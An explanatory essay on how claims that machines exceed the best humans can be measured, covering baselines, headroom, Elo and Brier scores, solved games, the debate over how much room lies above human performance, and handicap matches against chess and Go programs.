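# Where machines exceed the best humans, and how that can be measured

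## What it means to exceed the best human

A machine is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best people can, under stated conditions. How much a claim of superhuman performance means depends on whether anyone can check it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and researchers have since claimed superhuman performance for programs that play Go, predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and prove theorems.

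Anyone who doubts that a chess engine (a chess-playing program) is stronger than the world champion can watch the two play, and the rules determine who has won. It is harder to check a claim that a machine is wiser than any philosopher. If the machine writes an essay on what living people owe to future ones, and the leading philosophers reject its conclusion, it may have understood something they missed, or it may be wrong. No match or experiment would show which. A vote among philosophers would not help either, since the claim is that the machine has better judgement than they do.

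### The terms, with an example

Suppose biologists record the songs of 1,000 birds and then catch each bird to confirm its species. Their list of species is the *ground truth*, the accepted correct answers, fixed independently of the judgement of whoever takes the test. The best birdwatcher in the country, well rested, well paid and using the usual software, names 820 birds correctly. This is the *best-human baseline*, the score of the strongest people available when they are prepared, motivated and using their usual tools on the same task as the machine. Fifty recordings are too faint for any listener, human or machine, to identify the bird, so the *ceiling*, the best score any performer could reach, is 950 (leaving aside lucky guesses). The *headroom* is the distance from the baseline to the ceiling, here 130 birds. A machine that names 924 correctly has a *margin* of 104 birds over the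 baseline, which is four-fifths of the headroom.

If instead nobody catches the birds and the answer key is whatever the same birdwatcher hears, the birdwatcher automatically scores 1,000, and every bird that only the machine recognises counts as a machine error. The real headroom is still 130 birds, but the *measurable headroom*, the part that the available test can detect, drops to zero.

Writing on AI often uses "superhuman" more loosely than this. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes language models (the programs behind chatbots) that are called superhuman because they exceed average human accuracy on a set of questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes part of the problem to definitions that don't specify which humans are meant, so that success depends on quietly choosing a favourable comparison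 group. For example, a program could identify birdsong better than the average person while knowing only a dozen garden birds.

### What a measured claim needs

A claim that a machine exceeds the best human has to be checked against something other than human opinion, but opinion can easily affect the measurement. SQuAD is a reading test in which the reader picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of its first version calculated a human score. They collected at least three people's answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt and used the others as the correct answers. The score therefore measures how often people pick the same words, and a program that has learnt which words most people pick can exceed it without reading any better than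 they do. A *verifier*, meaning any procedure that checks a proposed answer, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a laboratory measurement, avoids this problem. Where human graders are the only judges available, the rate at which they agree limits how large a difference their verdicts can show.

The scale also has to extend past the human level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, points out that a really good model and an extremely good one will both score 100% on the same test, so the test can't distinguish them. If the best person already answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly, a machine can score at most two points higher, and a couple of errors in the answer key can erase that margin. Matches against ever stronger opponents have no such maximum score, although perfect play sets a limit in games that mathematicians have solved. Forecasting also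 has a limit, because outcomes depend partly on chance and some error is unavoidable.

The best humans need to be tested on the same terms as the machine, and researchers rarely pay for this. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, did. It recruited 24 people with research experience close to the tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, and the best human attempt became the baseline. That is a demanding standard, though the best of two or three attempts can still fall well short of what the world's leading specialist would manage. By contrast, the "best human" in *MANBench* (2025), a test that combines images and text, was a 21-year-old student who came top among the participants. *MANBench*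 acknowledges that this was not the highest expertise in the world.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much testing conditions alone can change human scores. They asked 153 people questions about pictures. Each participant saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. People got 66.9% right when they glimpsed the picture without knowing the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. On one of the ten sets of questions, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Of 20 AI models answering the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and only 6 beat the higher one. Even the higher score is not a best-human baseline, because participants could not zoom in. They got 60.6% on a set of questions about small details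 in large images, whereas the set's creators had reported a human score of about 99% on the full set in its original format.

A machine can also have the higher average score and still fail on cases that nearly everyone gets right, and for a pilot or a bank's security system the worst case may matter more than the typical one. In the same experiment, each model got right between 32 and 71 questions that most unhurried people got wrong, yet individual models missed as many as 353 of the 960. An average score is a poor guide to how well a machine would perform against an adversary, who would look for the questions it misses.

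It also matters whether the machine has beaten one expert or a team with tools. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 analysis by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gathers human results from many tests. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, it lists 77% for individual crowd workers and 98% for a panel, which got credit for a puzzle when at least two members found the answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the human figure is 35%. About 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and the figure counts every problem that at least one team solved. Presumably no single member did that well, and the teams would have done better with a month to work.

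### Claims that failed on the baseline

Two older disputes show what goes wrong when researchers take little care with the human side of the comparison. Both involve programs that newer ones surpassed long ago, so neither dispute indicates what machines can do now.

In the 2010s researchers tested learning programs on some sixty video games for the Atari console. They scored each program on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was the result of a human player:

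normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

Rainbow, a leading Atari program of the time, had a median score of about 200% across the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the usual human player is 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) points out that this human was a beginner. World records existed for 58 of the games, and the median record was 4,400% on the same scale. When the paper put the record holder at 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. The paper's own improved program, run under stricter rules and without the usual time limit, had a median of about 3% on this new scale.

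World records are a harsh standard. A record is the best game any registered player ever had, sometimes after hours at the console, while the program's figure was an average over 100 games. A fair baseline is probably below the record, but it is far above a beginner's score.

The second dispute was about language understanding. SuperGLUE was a collection of ten tests of reading and inference, and by 2023 the leading systems outscored people on six of them. Tedeschi and colleagues examined how the human scores were produced. On most of the tests, the systems had answered every question and people had answered only a sample, in one case as small as 3%. Pay for one test averaged $3.60 an hour. For another, a true-or-false test, the pay rate was unknown and people got 18% of the answers wrong. Some answer keys were also faulty. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute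 for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. In another key, "Mass of the object" was marked right and "The object's mass" wrong. A program trained on similar questions can learn the patterns in a faulty key, but a careful reader who answers correctly loses the mark. Tedeschi and colleagues wrote that without a fair test, nobody could claim that people were ahead either.

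Standards for human baselines have followed. In a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Wei and colleagues judged that existing baselines were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between humans and AI, and drew up a checklist for collecting and reporting better ones. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, give similar information: how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline must explain why.

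Human baselines are often missing or poorly reported. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports introducing tests of visual question answering. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and about 28 others gave a human score without the number of participants. One report mentioned a time limit.

### Human tiers on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Models quickly approach the maximum score on single tests, so Epoch AI combines many tests. Its Capabilities Index, developed with researchers from Google DeepMind, gives each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, plus a slope for how fast scores on that test rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between capability and difficulty. A model far below a test's difficulty scores no better than guessing, and one far above it scores close to 100%, so the test is most informative for models in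 between. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can place them all on one scale, even models with no test in common. The version Epoch AI described in late 2025 covered about 40 tests and 200 models.

The resulting numbers have no obvious meaning in themselves. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore entered groups of people into the fit as if they were models, using technical and scientific tests only:

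| Group | Who belongs to it | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | Specialists at PhD level, or professionals | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Majority votes or team scores | 2.97 |
| Top performer | Elite individuals and best recorded results | 4.53 |

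GPT-5, the strongest model in the database at the time, stood at 2.81, above the single expert and below the committee.

Most of the human groups in this table rest on only two to four scores. In the lab's list of technical tests, the top tier rests on the best player's result on a geography test and a mathematics score by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scores are 90%, where the S-curve is already flattening, so a small change in either would move the tier a long way. Two samples of "domain experts" who took the same science exam, GPQA Diamond, scored 81% and 70%. Any date on which models "passed the experts" is therefore uncertain too.

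People and machines do not find the same things hard, and one number per performer cannot represent both orders of difficulty. The lab had removed eight tests that are easy for people and were hard for AI, such as ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense. With those tests back in, the average human ranked above the domain expert in the fit. This was because ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which count as difficult since machines struggled with them, and experts had mostly taken the difficult science exams.

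A version with four axes followed at the end of August 2026. The leading models were above every human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average human, though experts were still ahead, and on long computer tasks they had roughly reached the skilled generalist. The fourth axis, for older question-answering tests, had no results from current models. These placements are tentative, since only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a score, and four of ten runs of the analysis placed the human tiers differently. Much of the lead in science also comes from breadth of recall. People with doctorates in chemistry scored 43% on one chemistry test, which reflects the range of the questions more than the chemists' ability.

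None of this shows that a model could take over an expert's job. The tests are closed problems under controlled conditions, and the lab itself warns that they leave out ambiguity, social context, judgement under uncertainty and long stretches of iterative work. Kearns points out that users care about whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on a particular set of problems. A test score is evidence about an ability, but concluding that the system has that ability takes further argument.

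### Elo ratings and Brier scores

Two scales serve better than a percentage of correct answers when performers are very good. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures playing strength from results alone. If one player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

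where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. With a lead of 800 the exponent is −2, so E = 1/1.01, or 99%, which could mean 99 wins and one loss in a hundred games, or 98 wins and two draws. After each game the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, more of them if the result was a surprise. The scale has no top value, and a program that beats everyone simply keeps rising until its results match the prediction.

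The Elo formula is reasonably accurate. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) analysed 7.7 million tournament games. Among players with an average rating around 2,400, those who had the white pieces and a 200-point lead won 69% of their games and drew 17%. Their score of 78% is slightly above the prediction, as expected given the advantage of moving first. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) found larger errors when ratings are far apart, with weaker humans doing better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts and weaker engines doing worse. The 99% figure is therefore more an extrapolation than a count of results. Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players who produced them. The engines in Berg's data had ratings of up to 3,496 and the human world champion Magnus Carlsen had 2,872, but the engines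 earned theirs against other engines, so subtracting one from the other gives at best a rough idea of the gap.

For forecasts that take the form of probabilities, the usual measure comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Code an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a constant forecast of 50% always costs 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

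Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters who "hedge" to please the scoring system, and his score gives them no reason to. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero exactly when f equals p, so the honest forecast is the best one. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster. When the true chance is 30%, no human or machine can expect a score below 0.21.

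### Ground truth as a training signal

A test used to score a machine can usually also be used to train it. The rules that determine who won a chess match can also determine who won each of millions of practice games, and a developer can adjust the program after each one to make winning moves more likely. This is one reason machines have moved furthest ahead in fields with checkable answers, and training with rewards based on such answers is now standard. The training reward must match the score that matters, which was not always the case in the Atari tests. Researchers capped every reward at 1 during training, so a strike in *Bowling* earned the program no more than a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues describe how the program learnt to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

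## How much room can exist above the best human

If the best people are already close to the ceiling, even a perfect machine will look only slightly better. For most tasks, nobody knows where the ceiling is. A few games are exceptions, because computers have calculated the result of perfect play.

### How computers solve games

Checkers, Othello and chess involve no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a definite result if neither side makes a mistake, either a win for one side or a draw. *Solving* a game means computing that result. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels in *Checkers Is Solved*. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but no way to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

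Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the team, at the University of Alberta, worked from both the start and the end of the game. Working backwards, it began with one-piece positions, which are wins for whoever owns the piece, then took all positions with two pieces, then three, and so on. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses. It is a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins, and otherwise it is a draw. By 2005 the team had a database of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces.

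Programs searched forward from the opening moves until each line of play reached the database. They could skip most lines, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires considering every move by the opponent but only one adequate reply to each. If there are b moves to consider at each turn, looking d moves ahead involves about b^d positions, and in the best case this shortcut cuts the number to about b^(d/2). With eight moves at each turn and ten moves ahead, that is roughly 33,000 positions instead of a billion. The forward search still covered about 10¹⁴ positions, and it showed that checkers is a draw.

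Othello has around 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) started from the roughly three million positions that can arise when 50 of the 64 squares are still empty, and used a strong Othello program to estimate the result of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of them that would together prove that perfect play ends in a draw if the estimates were right. Solving 1.5 billion later positions confirmed all 2,587 estimates. Expert players had long suspected that Othello was a draw.

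Poker needs a different definition of solving, since players can't see each other's cards and even a perfect player loses many hands. In 2015 researchers essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself. After each pass through the whole game, it calculated how much more each alternative action would have earned, then chose the actions with the largest missed gains more often. After 1,579 passes, the most damaging opponent possible could win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Luck swings a single hand by about five big blinds. The researchers called the game "essentially" solved because someone who used that ideal counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

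### Errors by champions and by strong programs

Once a computer has solved a position, anyone can check people's earlier beliefs about it. Grayson (2007) reports in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that checkers masters thought for 97 years that White would always win a certain position, and that the Alberta program Chinook refuted them in less than a second. Poker players had disagreed about whether to open a hand by just matching the forced bet, which the solved strategy does 0.06% of the time. The strategy also plays more hands from the non-dealer's seat than most people do.

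Chess as a whole is far from solved, but *endgame tablebases*, built backwards like the checkers database, give the perfect-play result for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used the six-piece tables to count blunders, defined as moves that worsen the result the player could have forced, for example by turning a win into a draw. It covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments between the world's strongest players.

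Blunders became steadily rarer as ratings rose, but players rated 2,700, among the best in the world, still made them. The position mattered even more than the player. If β is the share of legal moves that are blunders, the blunder rate roughly followed

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%. So there is measurable room above the champions even with only six pieces left, in positions that a lookup table plays perfectly.

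Programs much stronger than any champion also have room to improve. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the strongest open-source Go program against an exact solver in endgame puzzles. KataGo won 90.8% of games from one set of starting positions that perfect play always wins. On 22 harder puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, it found a correct move 74% of the time with a short search, and longer searches were not reliably better. In one puzzle it suggested three different losing moves on different runs and never found the single winning one. In another it found a winning move but abandoned it after searching for longer. These puzzles are artificial and are decided by half a point, so they are weak evidence about how KataGo would do in a whole game. Still, Husna and Müller describe a similar result in awari, a board game played with seeds or stones. Its two leading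 programs had a reputation for near-perfect play until other researchers solved the game and found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

A perfect player does not necessarily get the best possible score against people. Takizawa's program will never lose at Othello, but it is not guaranteed to win after its opponent makes a mistake. The checkers proof doesn't guarantee this either. Nine Men's Morris, another old board game, is a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that chooses between drawn positions according to how hard they are for its opponent to hold. When the program steered towards one especially difficult kind of draw, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

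A game like checkers has two ceilings on performance. Against a perfect opponent, the best possible result is a draw, and the champion Marion Tinsley may have been close to achieving that regularly, since he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Against fallible opponents the ceiling is higher, and it rises as the player learns what mistakes people make. Neither ceiling is known for chess or Go, but matches in which the machine plays with a handicap give an indirect estimate.

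### The limit set by chance

*Irreducible error* is error that chance makes unavoidable, such as the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score.

Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 0.8. A perfect forecaster says 0.8 every time, and a slightly too cautious person says 0.7.

| | Score if the event happens (80% of the time) | Score if it does not (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
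| Perfect forecaster | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Person who says 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Perfect forecaster's advantage | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

The person has only 0.01 of headroom, and luck easily hides it. On one question in five the person actually beats the perfect forecaster. The advantage on a single question takes one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08. Averaged over n independent questions, its standard error is 0.08/√n. The headroom equals two standard errors when

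2 × 0.08/√n = 0.01

which gives √n = 16 and n = 256. Even with 256 questions, a study would have only about an even chance of observing a gap that large. For an 80% chance it would need about 500. Real questions are also rarely independent. Fifty questions about the same election may all turn on one polling error, and then they count for far fewer than fifty.

The number of questions needed to detect headroom grows quickly as forecasters improve. If the true probability is p and a person's forecast is off by d, the headroom is d² and the required number is 16p(1 − p)/d². Someone who says 0.75 instead of 0.7 has a headroom of 0.0025, which takes 1,344 questions to detect by the same standard. A tournament with a hundred questions could therefore show no difference between a very good forecaster and a perfect one.

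All this assumes a fixed probability of 0.8, but a probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these events were certain to happen, the other half had a probability of 0.6, and some available evidence distinguished the two groups. A forecaster who found that evidence would expect a score of 0 on the first group and 0.24 on the second, or 0.12 on average. The person who always says 0.7 would still expect 0.17. The headroom is now 0.05, five times as large, and about ten questions would be enough to detect it.

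Anyone claiming that people are close to the ceiling needs to know how much of the apparent randomness would disappear with better use of the evidence. Meteorologists can estimate this for weather by studying how fast small errors in their models grow, but no comparable calculation exists for wars or elections.

### The argument that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading impression of how much room there is above the best human. They say that human ability is not fixed by biology, because people are powerful thanks to their tools, which now include AI. They therefore think a machine should be compared with people who have tools of their own.

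In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see speed as the main human weakness. Chess rewards examining enormous numbers of lines, which a person can't do, so the human partner in a human–machine chess team can do little better than defer to the machine. They argue that most work doesn't require fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. So they expect relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it has in chess. In many others, they think, the irreducible error is high and people are essentially at the limit already.

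They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". By trained humans they mean particularly teams, and especially teams with "simple automated tools". The restriction to self-interest matters because they don't think much follows from experiments in which people lose nothing by being persuaded, or lose a £20 bonus that goes to charity. They also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

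*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, clarified the forecasting claim. It argues that irreducible error can change over time, since better polling would lead to better forecasts. But forecasting, unlike chess, has a fairly simple computational structure, so on this view an enormous amount of computation brings no decisive advantage, and a well-trained team with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the available data.

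Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the nature of the task and don't measure the irreducible error. Their argument also depends on speed being the human limit that matters most. A forecaster who could read every local newspaper in forty languages might find evidence that splits the 0.8 events into two groups. That would take reading and memory more than fast sequential calculation, and a small team with a spreadsheet couldn't match it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the extra reading would contain little useful information, and they may be right, but that needs to be measured.

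### The argument that much room remains

Critics reply that there is no reason to expect human performance to be near any limit. Steve Newman, a software engineer, made a version of this case in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, published in February 2025, before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Newman notes that a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. People are bad at multiplication because the brain didn't evolve for it, not because it is fundamentally difficult. They are much better at chess, where a sense for patterns helps, but machines still win because it also helps to check thousands of separate lines.

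Newman suspects that most valued modern work resembles chess in this way. Evolution did not optimise people for managing a research programme or finding the principle behind a set of data. Machines could overtake people at such work without having better judgement, either by working through thousands of steps of reasoning quickly or by memorising vast libraries of facts. Newman also takes the rare achievements of someone like Einstein as a sign that most people are well below the limit. Newman accepts that human ability could be close to a universal limit in some fields, but sees no evidence for it.

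Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not reliably outline every cat in a photograph until the 2010s, though people find the second task far easier. According to Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the skills that had been evolving longest to be the hardest to reproduce. Seeing and moving are far older than mathematics and election forecasting, which are very recent. If the same reasoning applies to the limits on human performance, the room above the best humans should be largest in the fields that modern economies pay for.

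Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, applied the evolutionary point to forecasting. He argued that life on the African savanna put no pressure on anyone to achieve the best possible Brier score, so it would be odd if people had achieved it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim about being close to the limit concerns trained people with modern data and tools, not the unaided brain.

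That answers the objection as Alexander put it. The evolutionary argument is also weak because it concerns the brain and not the task. Nobody evolved to predict a fair coin, yet anyone can do it as well as possible by saying 50% every time. If elections were nearly as random given all the available evidence, people would forecast them about as well as possible without any special talent. Other fields give the critics a better argument. A machine became far better at predicting the shapes of proteins than human experts had been after years of effort with computers of their own, and speed alone doesn't explain that. Before then, someone might have mistaken the experts' slow progress for a natural limit.

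In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still defending the wider framework in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would affect employment slowly and that governments should respond to misuse by strengthening society's defences and make only limited use of restrictions on AI companies. Their essays that month covered policy and the evaluation of AI agents and did not address the limits of forecasting or persuasion.

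### Results that would distinguish the two views

The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be a machine that repeatedly beat trained teams at geopolitical forecasting, given the same questions and deadline, with enough independent questions to rule out luck. Such a win would prove that it was possible to forecast better than the teams, even if the true ceiling remained unknown. The two sides would first have to agree on how large a gap counts as "meaningful", since the essay gives no figure. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score could matter a great deal to an insurer and very little to a newspaper reader.

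They would also have to agree on which tools the human team may use. If the team can consult the machine it is competing with, it can copy the machine's forecasts and never do much worse, so the prediction could hardly fail. The prediction could fail if the team were limited to "simple automated tools".

A tie would be harder to interpret. People and machines might both have reached the irreducible error, or the machines might still be improving and just happen to be level with people that year. Results over several years would help. If machines from different developers all levelled off at the best teams' score despite more computing power and better training, that would be good evidence for a ceiling there, though machines trained on much the same text could all be missing the same evidence. If the machines instead matched the best teams and kept improving at the same rate, the critics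 would be right, at least about forecasting.

Persuasion is harder to test. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to a machine or a trained human persuader, then record whether they did something clearly bad for them. No ethics committee would allow very high stakes, so researchers will probably have to extrapolate from experiments where people have little to lose.

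## Contests with a winner fixed by rules

The first undisputed cases of machines beating the best people were in games. The rules determine every result, so players can repeat a contest until luck averages out, and a program that trains against itself isn't limited to the skill of any human teacher.

### From human games to self-play

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, relied little on machine learning. Its engineers and their grandmaster advisers wrote by hand most of the rules it used to judge positions, and special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second.

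That approach did not work for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Go has too many possible moves for a search to cover, and nobody managed to write down what makes a position good. Google DeepMind had AlphaGo learn this instead. The company trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016).

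In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started from random moves and learned by playing itself. For any position, its network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search used these numbers to explore promising continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network made later searches better, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

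The team also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but within a day the self-taught program was the stronger player. A program that copies people also copies their mistakes. In self-play, a mistake tends to lose games, and the opponent is always about as strong as the program itself.

### Why even matches stop measuring

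In January 2019 an 18-year-old South Korean professional, Shin Jin-seo, lost to HanDol, a Go program from NHN Entertainment. According to Aju News, Shin was the fifth professional in a row to lose to it, and thought his generation would find it hard to win "even if they work hard".

Five straight wins are weak evidence of a large lead. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points on the Elo scale, would win five in a row one time in 20. A score of 100–0 is much stronger evidence and implies a lead of at least about 600 points, but it sets no upper limit. Leaving draws aside, a player 800 points behind would lose all hundred games about 37% of the time, and one 1,200 points behind would do so about 90% of the time.

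A handicap solves this problem. The weaker side gets a head start, which the organisers adjust until each side wins about half the games. Each game then provides information, because either player might win. Startup Recipe carried the announcement of such a test in Seoul in April 2026. Seven professionals would each play one game against a Go program running on a single graphics card, and the handicap would go up or down by one stone after each game, staying between an even game and nine stones.

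### Chess without a rook

A chess player who loses a rook for nothing against a strong opponent would normally resign. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has built versions of its engine that try to win despite starting without a rook, a knight or even the queen. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a test of these versions against players at a Jerusalem club on 29 November 2025. The time limit was slow, at 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. In 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

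Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points over the opponents' average rating of 2,166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2,321. That is the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. Leela reached it while playing at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on one home computer.

With only 31 games, chance alone makes this number uncertain by more than 100 points in either direction. It is probably also a little low, because 12 of the 17 people who faced the rook handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their real strength. The engine's settings also lowered its rating. Its developers tune it for opponents strong enough to keep the game even, so it often accepts an early draw against weaker ones. Its performance rating against titled players was 2,417.

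Most of the people who lost had not made obvious blunders. The project used Stockfish, another leading engine, to score the accuracy of each player's moves as a percentage. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97%, and some people lost with 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something or ran short of time.

The time limit matters a great deal. The project also collected blitz games that Leela had played since February 2025, starting without a rook, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most of these games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' average rating was 2,714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2,909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games.

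At the slow time limit, the project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight. The knight estimate is much less certain because only two of the Jerusalem games used that handicap, though Leela won both, including one against the top-rated player in the field, who was rated 2,463.

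Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on home computers, set a harder challenge in early 2026. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high online blitz rating to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% against strong players in about the first 300 games, with three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Over more than 400 further games, the only person to come out ahead was Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, who finished 20–14 up after a losing first day. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, which is a lot to play in three minutes, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added.

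### Go with two stones

Shin Jin-seo later became the world's top-ranked player. In July 2026 he played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the open-source program that Husna and Müller tested on endgame puzzles. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation (*komi*), but here KataGo received only half a point. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 put Shin's head start at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), while the technology site IT之家 gave 18.5 in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026).

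The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then a 30-second overtime period. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the organisers did not let it calculate while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model made for home gaming computers.

In the first game, KataGo's opening was so strange that Shin expected tricks and defended too cautiously. He then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. His estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start, but it began to fall around move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

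He opened the second game with a memorized sequence that lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, which left less space for complications. Even so, he attacked a group of white stones in the middle of the game, and his estimated chance of winning dropped to 89% before he found the right replies. He won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. In the third game he avoided fighting almost entirely and won by 11.5. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Yonhap report, most people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success.

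PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap from its headline, but the result would mean something very different if the games had been played without one. Three games is also a small sample, since a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two of them about 16% of the time.

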